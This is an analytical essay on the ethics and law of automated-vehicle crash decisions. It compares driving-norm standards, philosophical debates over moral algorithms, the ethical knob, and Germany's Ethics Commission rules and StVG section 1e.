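Reference models can disagree about how quickly a good driver reacts. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes two models meant to represent good driving in an emergency. When Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared them with recordings of real drivers in 2024, one generally reacted later than the humans and the other earlier. The same car could therefore seem careful or slow, depending on which model it is compared with. These models are used to test how soon and how well a driver tries to avoid hitting anyone,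 and don't address the choice of whom to hit.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The first of the draft's ten principles is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road.

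The standard of a careful and competent driver is higher than that of an average driver because, as the government explains in its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious one, and others doubted that automated vehicles could meet it.

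When the government asked what careful and competent driving is, no clear definition emerged. Most people listed behaviours instead, which the government grouped under five themes:

- vehicle control
- anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- interacting with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

The government based its principles on behaviours because it can test behaviour before a car goes into service. It assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This assumption might be wrong if the tests miss rare situations in which the software does badly. The Act partly guards against this by requiring ministers to assess every year how automated vehicles on British roads have performed.

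A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same standard. The British government expects the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one who drives well enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner.

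## Whether driving norms are enough

A car that meets the standard of a careful and competent driver obeys traffic law, anticipates hazards and keeps a proper distance. Some philosophers and engineers think that it needs nothing more. Their argument has three premises:

1. Driving norms cover every case that matters.
2. The norms already carry society's moral judgement about how road users should treat one another.
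3. Adding a moral rule set would bring in errors or injustices that the norms avoid.

If all three premises are true, a manufacturer should teach its cars to drive well without relying on moral theory. But one premise can be false while the others are true. A norm may cover a case and still resolve it badly, and a moral rule may make things worse even where no norm applies.

### Li's expert driver

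*Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms* (Li, 2023) is one of the most direct defences of the view that driving norms are enough. Li Dashan, a philosopher at Shanghai University, separates two kinds of algorithm. First-order algorithms recognise traffic lights, give way to pedestrians and ambulances, and keep the car out of the emergency lane. These tasks have moral content, but they are skills any expert driver needs, and Li judges an expert by safety, efficiency and comfort. High-order algorithms apply a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Leben's maximin rule, to decide who gets hurt. Li distinguishes the two by whether the algorithm changes what the agent is. A timid man who pulls the switch in a trolley case becomes both the rescuer of five people and the killer of one. Li argues that a car programmed to make such choices would likewise no longer be just a good driver.

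Li thinks that cars can do without high-order algorithms. He points out that in the tunnel problem, signs tell drivers to slow down about a kilometre before a motorway tunnel, so a car that arrives too fast to stop has already failed at ordinary driving. If a bend hid the child, the remedy is better sensing and a slower approach. He compares the car to a cleaning robot that has to move a full bucket to clean the floor beneath it, but will spill the water if it does. He thinks its engineers should teach it to lift the bucket gently rather than to decide whether a dirty patch is worse than a puddle.

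He also doubts that anyone could program a car to apply a moral theory only in a dilemma. The software would have to establish that no third option exists, which is very hard to prove in an open street. This objection doesn't apply to a planner that scores every path, because it ranks collisions without detecting that it is in a dilemma.

Luo and Mei (2026) argue in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, a point-by-point reply to Li, that his distinction fails. The law requires cars to stop at red lights, and customers want a smooth ride, but neither involves a moral decision. In their view, the algorithms Li accepts are therefore not moral algorithms, and the debate was only ever about the ones he rejects. They also note that Li cannot consistently classify Davnall's rule of braking in a straight line. He calls it first-order because it reduces injuries,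 but then finds traces of high-order thinking in it.

Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun accept that better technology will prevent many collisions. It will not prevent all of them, particularly while automated cars share the road with human drivers. A manufacturer that programs no choice has still determined what its cars will do. Li argued that we don't need a moral algorithm to work out who is liable, because the causes of recent crashes were clear. Luo and Mei reply that a human driver was still in charge in those crashes, so we can learn little from them about cars without one.

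Both sides overstate their case on the distinction between moral rules and driving norms. "Give way to pedestrians" is an instruction about whom to protect, so a car that applies it has a small moral rule set, even though a legislature wrote the rule first. The more important question is whether good driving leaves a choice open, and one of Li's examples suggests that it does. He rejects the advice to always brake in a straight line because he thinks a car about to hit a huge truck head-on should swerve, even if it will probably overturn or injure a pedestrian. A driver who could only brake would not be an expert. But this swerve puts the passenger's life ahead of a bystander's safety, and the Ford principles, which are also presented as a description of good driving, forbid it. Somebody has to make a moral choice between these two accounts of good driving.

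Li also worries that a moral algorithm would make its supplier guilty in advance. Whoever wrote the instruction to favour one party would be a direct cause of every crash in which the car followed it, even if faulty brakes were enough to explain the crash. Luo and Mei reply that responsibility moves to the manufacturer anyway once there is no driver, and that under a public standard the supplier would no longer make the moral decision. They cite Germany's 2021 law on automated driving, which gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. Li had written that he knew of no law requiring a high-order algorithm, but the German law at least comes close to requiring one.

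Some driving norms include excuses for acting badly under pressure, which a designer with months to think cannot simply copy. Under the necessity defence, a human driver who swerves to escape a runaway vehicle and hits a pedestrian may be excused because the danger was immediate. A programmer who writes "protect the passenger first" faces no immediate danger, so she cannot use this defence.

### Whether a safe machine is enough

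In 2019 Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins made a broader case against building moral machines of any kind. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, reports their argument that engineers should make machines safe and that safety does not require moral reasoning. An automatic lift door that might close on someone, for example, can be made safe with a sensor. If being able to hurt people were a reason to give a machine moral reasoning, nearly every machine would need it, even a toaster. Where a machine is too complex to predict, van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict its surroundings. AlphaGo's designers cannot predict its next move, but this is harmless because it can only play Go.

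Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need moral judgement. They think a machine may need it in three kinds of situation: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, and when safety conflicts with a different value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. Even then, the machine needs it only if leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. They argue that a car will sometimes have to weigh one person's safety against another's with no time to ask anybody.

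Robbins later suggested "envelopment", which means enclosing a machine's task as a dishwasher encloses the washing-up. For cars, this would mean special zones with signs they could read in any weather, and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another. Today's robotaxi services have adopted only part of the idea, because they restrict where their cars drive but share those areas with other road users.

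Formosa and Ryan's example of a simple moral machine is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, because its designers hold that maximising happiness is right. Formosa and Ryan think a crude version is probably possible now. They leave open whether anyone should build one, but they see one possible advantage. A computer might have time to take moral considerations into account, whereas a human driver would have no time to think and would act on instinct.

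Their argument shows that somebody must decide whose safety comes first, but not that the car must, since engineers could still give it the fixed fallback of braking in its lane. The pedestrian-counting car would be worth building only if it did better than that fallback, even with its mistakes included. Suppose that swerving in a real case saves five people and kills one, a gain of four lives. If the software sometimes detects five people who are not there and swerves, killing a bystander, each such error loses one life. The rule does more harm than good once these errors are more than four times as common as real cases. Since real cases are very rare, even a small error rate could be too high. This is the strongest support for the claim that added moral rules bring error, although it applies to a rule about swerving, not to every moral rule.

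### Four hard cases

Luo and Mei offer a short moral rule set to compare with driving norms. It has four principles, each of which applies only within the limits set by those above it:

1. Everyone has an equal right to life.
2. People who obey traffic law take priority over people who break it.
3. The car should do the least harm.
4. If the harms are equal, the car should stay on course.

They give passengers no special priority and reject random choice as irresponsible. The table compares these principles with a strict duty of care, as in the Ford principles. Under that duty, the car may never endanger an uninvolved person to resolve a conflict with someone else.

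| Case | Strict duty of care | Luo and Mei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Five people ahead, one person in the free lane | Brake in the lane and hit the five | Hit the one, unless only the five were breaking the law |
| Two people to whom the car owes the same duty | Make the impact less severe, with no rule for choosing between them | Do the least harm, then stay on course |
| The car's own mistake endangers a pedestrian, and it could miss her only by hitting a wall | Brake towards the pedestrian | Probably hit the wall |
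| An animal ahead, and avoiding it would injure the passenger | Spare the passenger a serious injury, but no clear answer for a slight one | Probably the same |

**Five against one.** If the five ran out against a red light, the car brakes and hits them under both approaches. Many people would reject that answer if the five were schoolchildren. If the five were crossing lawfully, the two approaches give different answers. Gerdes argues that the car should stay in its lane because the person in the other lane did nothing wrong. Here the five did nothing wrong either, but the strict duty still forbids swerving because it would endanger someone who was safe. That prohibition conflicts with the preference for saving more lives, which was the most stable finding in the surveys. The prohibition can still be defended, since people beside a road rely on cars not to aim at them.

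The approaches differ less than they seem to once impact speed is considered. In the earlier example, a car is doing 100 km/h with five people 45 metres ahead. Braking cut the impact speed to about 49 km/h, while swerving without braking left it at 100. If the faster impact would certainly kill the one person in the swerve path, swerving causes fewer deaths on average only if the slower impact would kill each of the five with a probability above one in five.

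**Equal duties.** Suppose two cyclists collide and fall in front of the car, one on each side of the lane. Both are already too close, so steering towards either would not endanger anyone new. The strict duty therefore does not determine which to spare. Luo and Mei's principles settle the choice if staying on course would hit only one of them. If it would hit both, the car should steer to one side, but the principles do not specify which. This gap is easy to fill because, as Winfield's dithering robot showed, picking a side and sticking to it matters more than which side the car picks.

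The helmet objection applies again if only one cyclist wears a helmet, because an instruction to make the impact less severe could favor hitting that cyclist. Luo and Mei equate least harm with saving the greater number, so the helmet makes no difference on their reading, though it would if they measured expected injury instead.

The strict duty does worst when the car's own mistake creates the conflict. Suppose the software notices a red light too late while a pedestrian is crossing on green. The car can miss her only by steering into a wall, which would injure its passenger. Under the Ford principles, the car should not plan to hit either a wall or a person, so it brakes and hits her. But the reason Gerdes gave for keeping a conflict between the parties who created it now favors steering into the wall, because the car created this one. The passenger is innocent too, but she chose to ride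 in the car and has a seat belt and an airbag.

Luo and Mei do not say whether a car's offence counts against the people in it. If it does, the pedestrian has priority. Otherwise the least-harm principle applies, and hitting the wall will usually do less harm. A supporter of driving norms could add a rule that a car at fault must take the damage itself when its passengers would probably survive. That rule would be sensible, but it would also be an explicit instruction about whom to protect.

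Hardly anyone thinks a car should swerve to avoid a dog if that might kill a passenger. The Dutch court in the roe deer case took a similar view of risks to the driver. But braking hard might only bruise the passenger, and neither approach determines how much injury is acceptable to save a dog. Luo and Mei write about human lives and don't say whether an animal's death counts as harm. In practice, whoever sets the planner's penalty for hard braking will decide how to make this trade-off.

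Driving norms therefore cover more than their critics think. The strict duty gives at least a partial answer in all four cases, and a default could break most of the ties it leaves. The claim that the norms already reflect society's moral judgement is harder to defend, because many people would, on reflection, reject the duty's answers in two of the cases.

### Breaking a rule for safety

That claim is tested more often by everyday driving than by emergencies. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) asked when a car should break a traffic rule to reduce danger. They drew on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, the body that reviews the law there. The consultation had received 178 responses from manufacturers, police forces, charities and others. They also put the question informally to experts they knew.

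Opponents of any speeding said that limits already reflect reaction times and the physics of impacts, and that any tolerance would become the new limit. They thought a car should abandon, or never start, a manoeuvre that it can finish only by speeding. Others would let a car speed for at most five or ten seconds to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. Some also wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic, so that frustrated drivers would not try risky passes. Nobody wanted cars to go much faster than the limit.

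For example, a car passing a lorry that is doing 65 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit might need to gain another 40 metres on the lorry before it can pull in. At 80 km/h, it would spend another 9.6 seconds in the wrong lane, during which an oncoming car doing 80 km/h would cover 213 metres. Speeding at 95 km/h would halve the time to 4.8 seconds (ignoring the time needed to accelerate), and the oncoming car would cover 107 metres. But the car might be able to brake and drop back behind the lorry instead, in which case the opponents would be right.

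Respondents also disagreed about driving on pavements. British law forbids it except to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency, and courts have very rarely ruled on what the exception covers. Most respondents would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because children, older people and people who cannot see or hear the car may be unable to get out of its way.

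Reed and colleagues conclude that traffic rules are not enough. The rules depend on drivers using discretion and police overlooking most small offences, but an automated car records its speed continuously, so every infringement can be detected. Excessive caution also causes problems. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, possibly because they stopped where other drivers did not expect it.

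Reed and colleagues' remedy is an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what counts as good and bad driving. Governments would set it after public consultation, and cars would use it to decide, for instance, whether to exceed a speed limit. Reed and colleagues admit that nobody has yet supplied one. Any such function would also need weights like those in the risk algorithms. They predicted that automated cars on public roads would remain unrealistic without it or a complete overhaul of traffic rules. That prediction has not held in California, where driverless taxis are already routine without such a function.

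The disagreement is still important. It shows that the law has left some questions for human drivers to settle, but not that a car needs moral rules of its own. A legislature could decide many of these questions by writing a clearer exception into traffic law.

### The cyclist and the solid line

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about one such question. They showed them a video in which an automated car, taking its passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has a double yellow line, which the car may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no safe passing zone in sight.

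The interviewers asked what would happen next and why, but some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do. The only one who said that it should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one with a background in the law of automated vehicles. Several said that it should overtake, arguing that waiting would hold up traffic and that a car close behind might frighten the cyclist. Experts on both sides appealed to safety. One would follow to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another would pass to avoid disrupting the traffic. Agreeing that safety comes first was therefore not enough to settle what the car should do.

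The sample was small and came partly through personal contacts, and the question was mainly about prediction. Five of the experts expected a human driver to take over, which cannot happen in a driverless taxi. Perhaps the most useful remark came from a British safety consultant, who said that UK drivers may overtake a cyclist going slower than 10 mph in this situation. Where such an exception exists, the law and common sense don't conflict over very slow cyclists, so the car can pass one without relying on an ethical theory.

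The same research group has tried to build the weighing of reasons into software, and tested it on a similar case. The supervisor in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, which triggers replanning when a score falls too low, uses three scores between 0 and 1. They represent a policymaker who wants cars to stay in their lane, a cyclist who wants space, and a driver who wants to make progress. For example, once the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, the driver's score falls according to

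driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (seconds spent close behind − 10))

The threshold for each score is 0.7. When replanning, the planner may lower the penalty for entering a forbidden part of the road.

In simulation, the ordinary planner stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist, and arrived in 18 seconds. The supervisor shows which person's reasons prompted the change, so an investigator could check this later, but it does not choose among the alternatives.

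The numbers also reflect moral choices that are easy to miss. The policymaker's score falls gradually as the car moves over the centre line, although a real double yellow line has no such tolerance. By the published formula, the score reaches 0.7 only when the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line. The driver's impatience alone is enough to make the car reconsider obeying the law.

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) used similar scores to compare four complete manoeuvres: passing the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. The cyclist was riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. With equal weights for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could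 change the choice of manoeuvre.

Oddly, giving the cyclist equal weight produces the closest pass. One likely reason is that the method averages each score over the whole manoeuvre, so a brief fright counts for little against a long wait. The researchers added a term that penalises unequal weights, to stop designers from ignoring anybody. But for any given set of weights, the term multiplies the scores of all four manoeuvres by the same number, so it cannot change which one ranks first. Suryana and colleagues say they are exposing tensions, not endorsing illegal overtaking, and that they do not yet have a method for choosing the right weights.

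A simple rule setting a minimum passing distance would protect this cyclist better than weighing the reasons equally did, because the rule would hold however impatient other people were. Defenders of driving norms could emphasize this advantage more.

### Whether the norms are fair

Norms made for human drivers may be unfair to some road users, and a car that follows them would then repeat the unfairness. There is little evidence on this. Some of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed raised the concern, but the study collected opinions and did not measure how cars treat different people. One said that a car should give everyone the same consideration whatever their wealth or social identity. Another feared that lanes reserved for automated vehicles would shut out people who cannot afford one. A third said that the duty to avoid harm should also cover animals, which traffic law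 mostly treats as obstacles or property.

Rules that favour the law-abiding may be unfair because not everybody is equally able to obey. A young child or a person with dementia may step into the road without understanding the risk, and someone who lives on a street with no crossing has to cross somewhere. Luo and Mei defend priority for the law-abiding as fair to the innocent and as an incentive to follow the rules, but an incentive is useless for people who cannot respond to it. Dutch compensation law treats children under 14 differently for this reason. A car could similarly leave more room around anyone who might not follow the rules, though relying on the same information in a dilemma case would amount to using a personal characteristic.

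Driving norms also come from drivers' habits. One expert said that cars should adapt to local customs about who yields, while another warned against copying drivers who ignore the rules at roundabouts. The risk of copying bad habits is greatest for an end-to-end model, which learns from recordings of what drivers do. If drivers in a city routinely pass cyclists too closely, or fail to stop for people waiting at crossings in poorer districts, the model may learn to do the same. A developer can test for this by measuring how much room the cars leave different road users, and how often they yield to them, in different districts. Testing a million human drivers this way would be much harder.

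## Who sets the rules: passengers, manufacturers or legislators

Driving norms leave some choices open, such as whether a car that has run a red light should hit a wall to spare a pedestrian. Somebody has to make these choices before the car goes on the road. The passenger has an obvious claim to decide because her life may be at stake, and the manufacturer decides by default because it writes the software. Only legislators are accountable to people outside the car as well as those inside it.

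### Letting the passenger choose

Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, supports the passenger's claim with a medical comparison. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. A patient dying of cancer may want her doctor to switch it off, because the shocks could prolong a painful death, and most people would agree that this is her decision. If the maker had built the device so that nobody could switch it off, the maker would have decided for her. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy, because it settles a moral question on somebody's behalf in the way its designers chose.

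In his view, the car approaching the tunnel is a moral proxy too. Whether to die for a child is a deeply personal question, and reasonable people answer it differently. A designer who answers it without asking the passenger is paternalistic, like a doctor who operates without consent.

Millar's comparison supports letting a passenger choose to hit the wall, but it gives little support for letting her choose to hit the child. A patient who has her defibrillator switched off risks only her own life, and the right to refuse treatment has never included a right to direct harm towards other people.

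In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed giving passengers both options through an "ethical knob". At one end of the dial the car puts other people's lives first, at the other end it puts its passengers first, and in the middle it treats everyone alike. In a simple version, the passenger picks a setting *k* between 0 (altruistic) and 1 (egoistic), and the planner takes the path with the lowest

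k × (harm to passengers) + (1 − k) × (harm to everyone else)

In the tunnel problem, with the harms used earlier (0.7 to the passenger at the wall, 0.9 to the child), the car hits the wall at settings below about 0.56 and drives on at settings above that. With five children in the road, the threshold rises to about 0.87. At a setting of 1, the car would drive on regardless of the number of children.

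Contissa and his colleagues had a legal reason for this design. A programmer cannot plead necessity as a driver can, so the knob returns the decision to the person whose life is in danger. But a passenger who sets the knob before leaving home is in no immediate danger either, so the defence probably does not fit her much better than it fits the programmer.

Patrick Lin had already objected to adjustable ethics settings in 2014. He argued that a manufacturer shares responsibility for any bad option it offers, and that buyers might choose settings that discriminate between groups of people. The knob avoids the discrimination problem because it only distinguishes passengers from everyone else, but the manufacturer would still be selling a car with an egoistic setting.

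User-chosen values are harder to apply in taxis, where two strangers sharing a ride may want different settings. A parent would also be choosing for a child in the back seat. These values may suit a care robot better, because the robot mostly affects the person who chose them.

### One compulsory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that letting passengers choose the rules would leave everyone worse off, including those who most value that choice. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts in her own interest and all get a worse result than they could have had.

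Suppose Anna and Ben each own a car, and each is sometimes on foot near the other's car. In this example, which uses invented figures, a car that minimises total harm adds one in a million to its owner's chance of dying over a year, because it may sacrifice the owner. A car that always protects its owner adds nothing to the owner's chance, but adds three in a million to the other person's. Each cell of the table gives Anna's added risk and then Ben's, in millionths.

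| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises harm** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Anna's car protects Anna** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Anna lowers her risk by 1 if her car protects her, whatever Ben does. Ben can reason the same way, so both choose protection and face a risk of 3, although each would face a risk of only 1 if both cars minimised harm. Anna cannot fix this by giving up protection on her own, because that would only raise her risk to 4. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a single setting that minimises harm, and that even selfish people have a reason to welcome it.

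The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **A sacrifice saves more than it costs.** If a protective car added only 1 to the other person's risk instead of 3, Anna and Ben would each face a risk of 1 whether both cars protected their owners or both minimised harm. A compulsory rule would gain nothing. This is roughly the position in the tunnel problem, where there is one life on each side.
- **People face similar risks.** Suppose Anna hardly ever walks, so that Ben's protective car adds only 0.5 to her risk. She would then face a risk of 0.5 if everyone chose protection and 1 under the compulsory setting. The rule may still be right, but the reason for it would be fairness to Ben and not Anna's own interest.
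- **Owners care only about themselves.** By choosing protection, Anna saves herself 1 and costs Ben 3. If she cares about his risk even half as much as her own, she will choose to minimise harm without any law.
- **Individuals choose the settings.** In a robotaxi service, one company chooses for thousands of cars. A handful of companies can agree on a common standard much more easily than millions of owners, and a regulator can inspect what they do.
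- **The rule does not keep people out of safer cars.** In the 2015 surveys, people said they would be much less likely to buy a self-driving car if the law made it sacrifice passengers.

These assumptions are more plausible for everyday risks than for dilemma cases. A car that kept away from trucks by driving closer to cyclists would make its passengers slightly safer every day, but if every car did this, people would lose more as cyclists than they gained as passengers, so there is a good case for a common rule. Gogoll and Müller's argument also does not establish which common rule is best. A compulsory rule to brake in the lane would also stop owners from exploiting one another, and it would not require the car to compare victims.

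### What Mercedes-Benz said in 2016

Mercedes-Benz briefly seemed to have made the choice for its customers. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, reported remarks that Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance systems, had made to *Car and Driver*. According to the magazine, all future Level 4 and Level 5 Mercedes cars would prioritize their occupants. WGBH's *Carmakers question the future of the automobile, the driver and the industry* (2016) noted that carmakers had until then avoided discussing who would live and who would die.

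Von Hugo's reason was that if a car sacrifices its passengers to save some pedestrians, nobody knows what happens to those pedestrians next. "So you save the ones you know you can save," he told the magazine. The uncertainty is a sensible concern, but it doesn't justify giving passengers priority. A planner that multiplies each harm by its probability already allows for the chance that a sacrifice will achieve nothing, so putting passengers first as well counts the same uncertainty twice. The priority would also apply when a swerve would almost certainly save the pedestrian and only bruise the passenger.

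Fortune (2016) added a comment from Mercedes to its article on 20 October. Daimler, the parent company at the time, said that it had made no decision in favour of vehicle occupants, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

The correction withdrew one answer without giving another. A company can refuse to weigh lives, but its cars will still do something when a collision is unavoidable, and customers can't find out what. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) argues that neither companies nor private individuals may make decisions about life and death, except in emergencies such as when their own lives are at stake. But the state has a duty under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights to reduce deadly risks.

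### The German Ethics Commission

Two weeks before Morris's article appeared, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister had first met. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the German automobile club, a member of Daimler's management board and Volkswagen's head of research. The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The rules have no legal force, but the legislature later turned some of them into law.

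Rule 5 asks manufacturers to prevent dilemmas from arising, through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, or restrictions on where the cars operate. Three others concern what happens if prevention fails:

- **Rule 7** puts human life above animals and property.
- **Rule 8** states that a real choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so no program for it could be beyond ethical question.
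- **Rule 9** prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, meaning treating one person's death as the price of saving others. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

The Commission knew that even Rule 7 could have bad results. A car that hits a road tanker to avoid injuring someone might cause an oil spill, and one that damages a power grid might eventually hurt many more people. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

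The Commission's reasons for Rule 8 overlap with Millar's. In its example, a car on a hillside road meets several children playing. A human driver could choose between driving over the cliff and risking the children's lives, but in an automated car the programmer would already have chosen for him. The Commission thought that even if the programmer had chosen correctly, the driver would no longer be deciding for himself about his own death. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on the Commission, makes a similar point in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*: "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies." But the Commission did not propose a knob, and the software would still contain a decision even if programmers were forbidden to make it.

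German criminal lawyers discussed such cases long before Philippa Foot did. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose which of several people to kill. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers. Kirchmair points out that both were asking whether to punish a person afterwards. A court may excuse an official who had seconds to act without holding that everyone should do the same, so neither case shows how a legislator should program a million cars in advance.

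The report is least settled on whether numbers count. It contains three positions:

1. Programming that keeps the number of victims as low as possible could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. Before an accident, nobody knows who the victim will be, so the rule is in everyone's interest. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.
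2. Even in an emergency, it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save several others.
3. If several people are already in imminent danger, it seems reasonable to choose the course that costs the fewest lives.

One way to reconcile these positions is to let the car count only the people it already endangers, and never endanger somebody who was safe. This is close to the strict duty of care in the Ford principles. But it requires a test for who is already in danger, which the report does not supply. If five people are in the car's lane and one is in the next lane, that one person is safe only as long as the car stays in its lane. The Commission acknowledged that it had not reached a consensus and recommended further study.

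The vaccination argument also depends on a very demanding condition, which is that the rule lowers everyone's risk. The reductions can differ in size, but the argument fails for anyone whose risk goes up. A rule that counts people tends to steer cars away from buses and groups and towards people travelling alone, so a lone cyclist might gain less than a bus passenger, or even lose.

### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

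The Commission's refusal to offset lives against one another follows a constitutional case about terrorism. Section 14(3) of Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* held that the provision violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity where innocent people were on board.

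According to the court's summary, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), a state that kills the passengers to save people on the ground treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation. This is true even if they would probably die anyway, because the constitution protects a short remaining life as fully as a long one. The judges added that officials could not always be expected to have a complete picture of the situation when deciding. Shooting down a pilotless aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, would not have violated human dignity, because attackers bear the consequences of their own decisions. The provision was void even for those cases, but only because the federal government lacked the power to pass it.

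Kirchmair thinks the aircraft case is a misleading model for traffic. A fighter pilot ordered to fire aims at particular people whose deaths are almost certain, whereas a legislator who writes a rule for cars does not know who will be affected, and the car usually compares only probabilities of injury. Kirchmair suggests that road users form a "hazard community", since all of them face similar risks and any of them might be in the larger or the smaller group. Aircraft passengers and the people in a stadium below them do not share a risk in this way.

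However, the judges rejected an argument that resembles his. They called it an unrealistic fiction to suppose that people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down if hijackers seize it. People who walk to the shops have not agreed to die to save a larger group either. Kirchmair can reply that his argument is based on people's interests, not their consent. This is reasonable for small risks spread over a whole population, but it becomes less convincing as the chance of killing a particular person approaches certainty.

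Human dignity also implies that everyone's life has equal worth. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, raises the concern that if the law permits algorithms to decide about life and death, people could think it approves of valuing some lives more than others. This is a strong objection to weighing personal characteristics, but it applies less clearly to counting people, since a rule that counts each person as one gives them all the same weight.

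### What section 1e requires

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow cars without drivers in approved areas. Section 1e of the act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes it, is binding, and kept its wording on dilemmas when the legislature last amended the act in May 2026. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that

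- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it must harm one or another, with human life ranking highest;
- does not weigh people further by personal characteristics when it must endanger one life or another.

A 2022 ordinance added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". If the car can avoid endangering its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not give those people's protection lower priority than that of its occupants. This rules out von Hugo's reported policy and the egoistic half of the ethical knob. The rule does not prohibit a car from putting its occupants last. The Ethics Commission had opposed that too, on the grounds that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others.

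Under section 1e, passengers can switch the automated system off at any time, and the car must then bring itself to a safe stop. The section guarantees them no other control over the car's driving. The manufacturer must declare that the car meets the requirements. For cars that need a national permit, the Federal Motor Transport Authority checks them against the technical annex to the ordinance, according to the text on Verkehrslexikon. The act now also recognises European type approval as an alternative way to meet the permit requirement.

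The act may eventually produce better evidence about dilemmas. It requires the car's keeper to store data, including speed, position and acceleration, whenever the car has an accident or a near miss, or swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly. The authority can demand these records. They might show how often a car had two manoeuvres available that would have hurt different people, which ordinary crash records do not. So far there has been little to record. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complains in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that Germany's move from trials to regular driverless service has stalled.

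### What counts as weighing a personal characteristic

The ban on weighing personal characteristics is not simple to apply to a motion planner. Section 1e does not list the characteristics. The Ethics Commission named age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, which are presumably the ones the legislature meant.

A planner needs some of this information for other purposes. A young child is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so it is safer for the car to slow down when it detects one. Here the planner uses age to predict movement, without giving the child's life extra weight. The act also prohibits weighting only where the car must endanger one life or another, so the prohibition does not apply to ordinary driving.

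In practice, it is hard to separate rules for ordinary driving from rules for unavoidable crashes. Suppose a manufacturer adds a penalty for coming close to children so that its cars pass them more slowly. The penalty stays in the cost function when a crash becomes unavoidable, and could then steer the car away from a child and into an adult. The manufacturer could switch the penalty off in an emergency, but a planner that scores every path in the same way has no obvious point at which an emergency begins. A safer design would use the same harm model for every pedestrian but treat children's movements as less predictable, so that the car leaves them more room.

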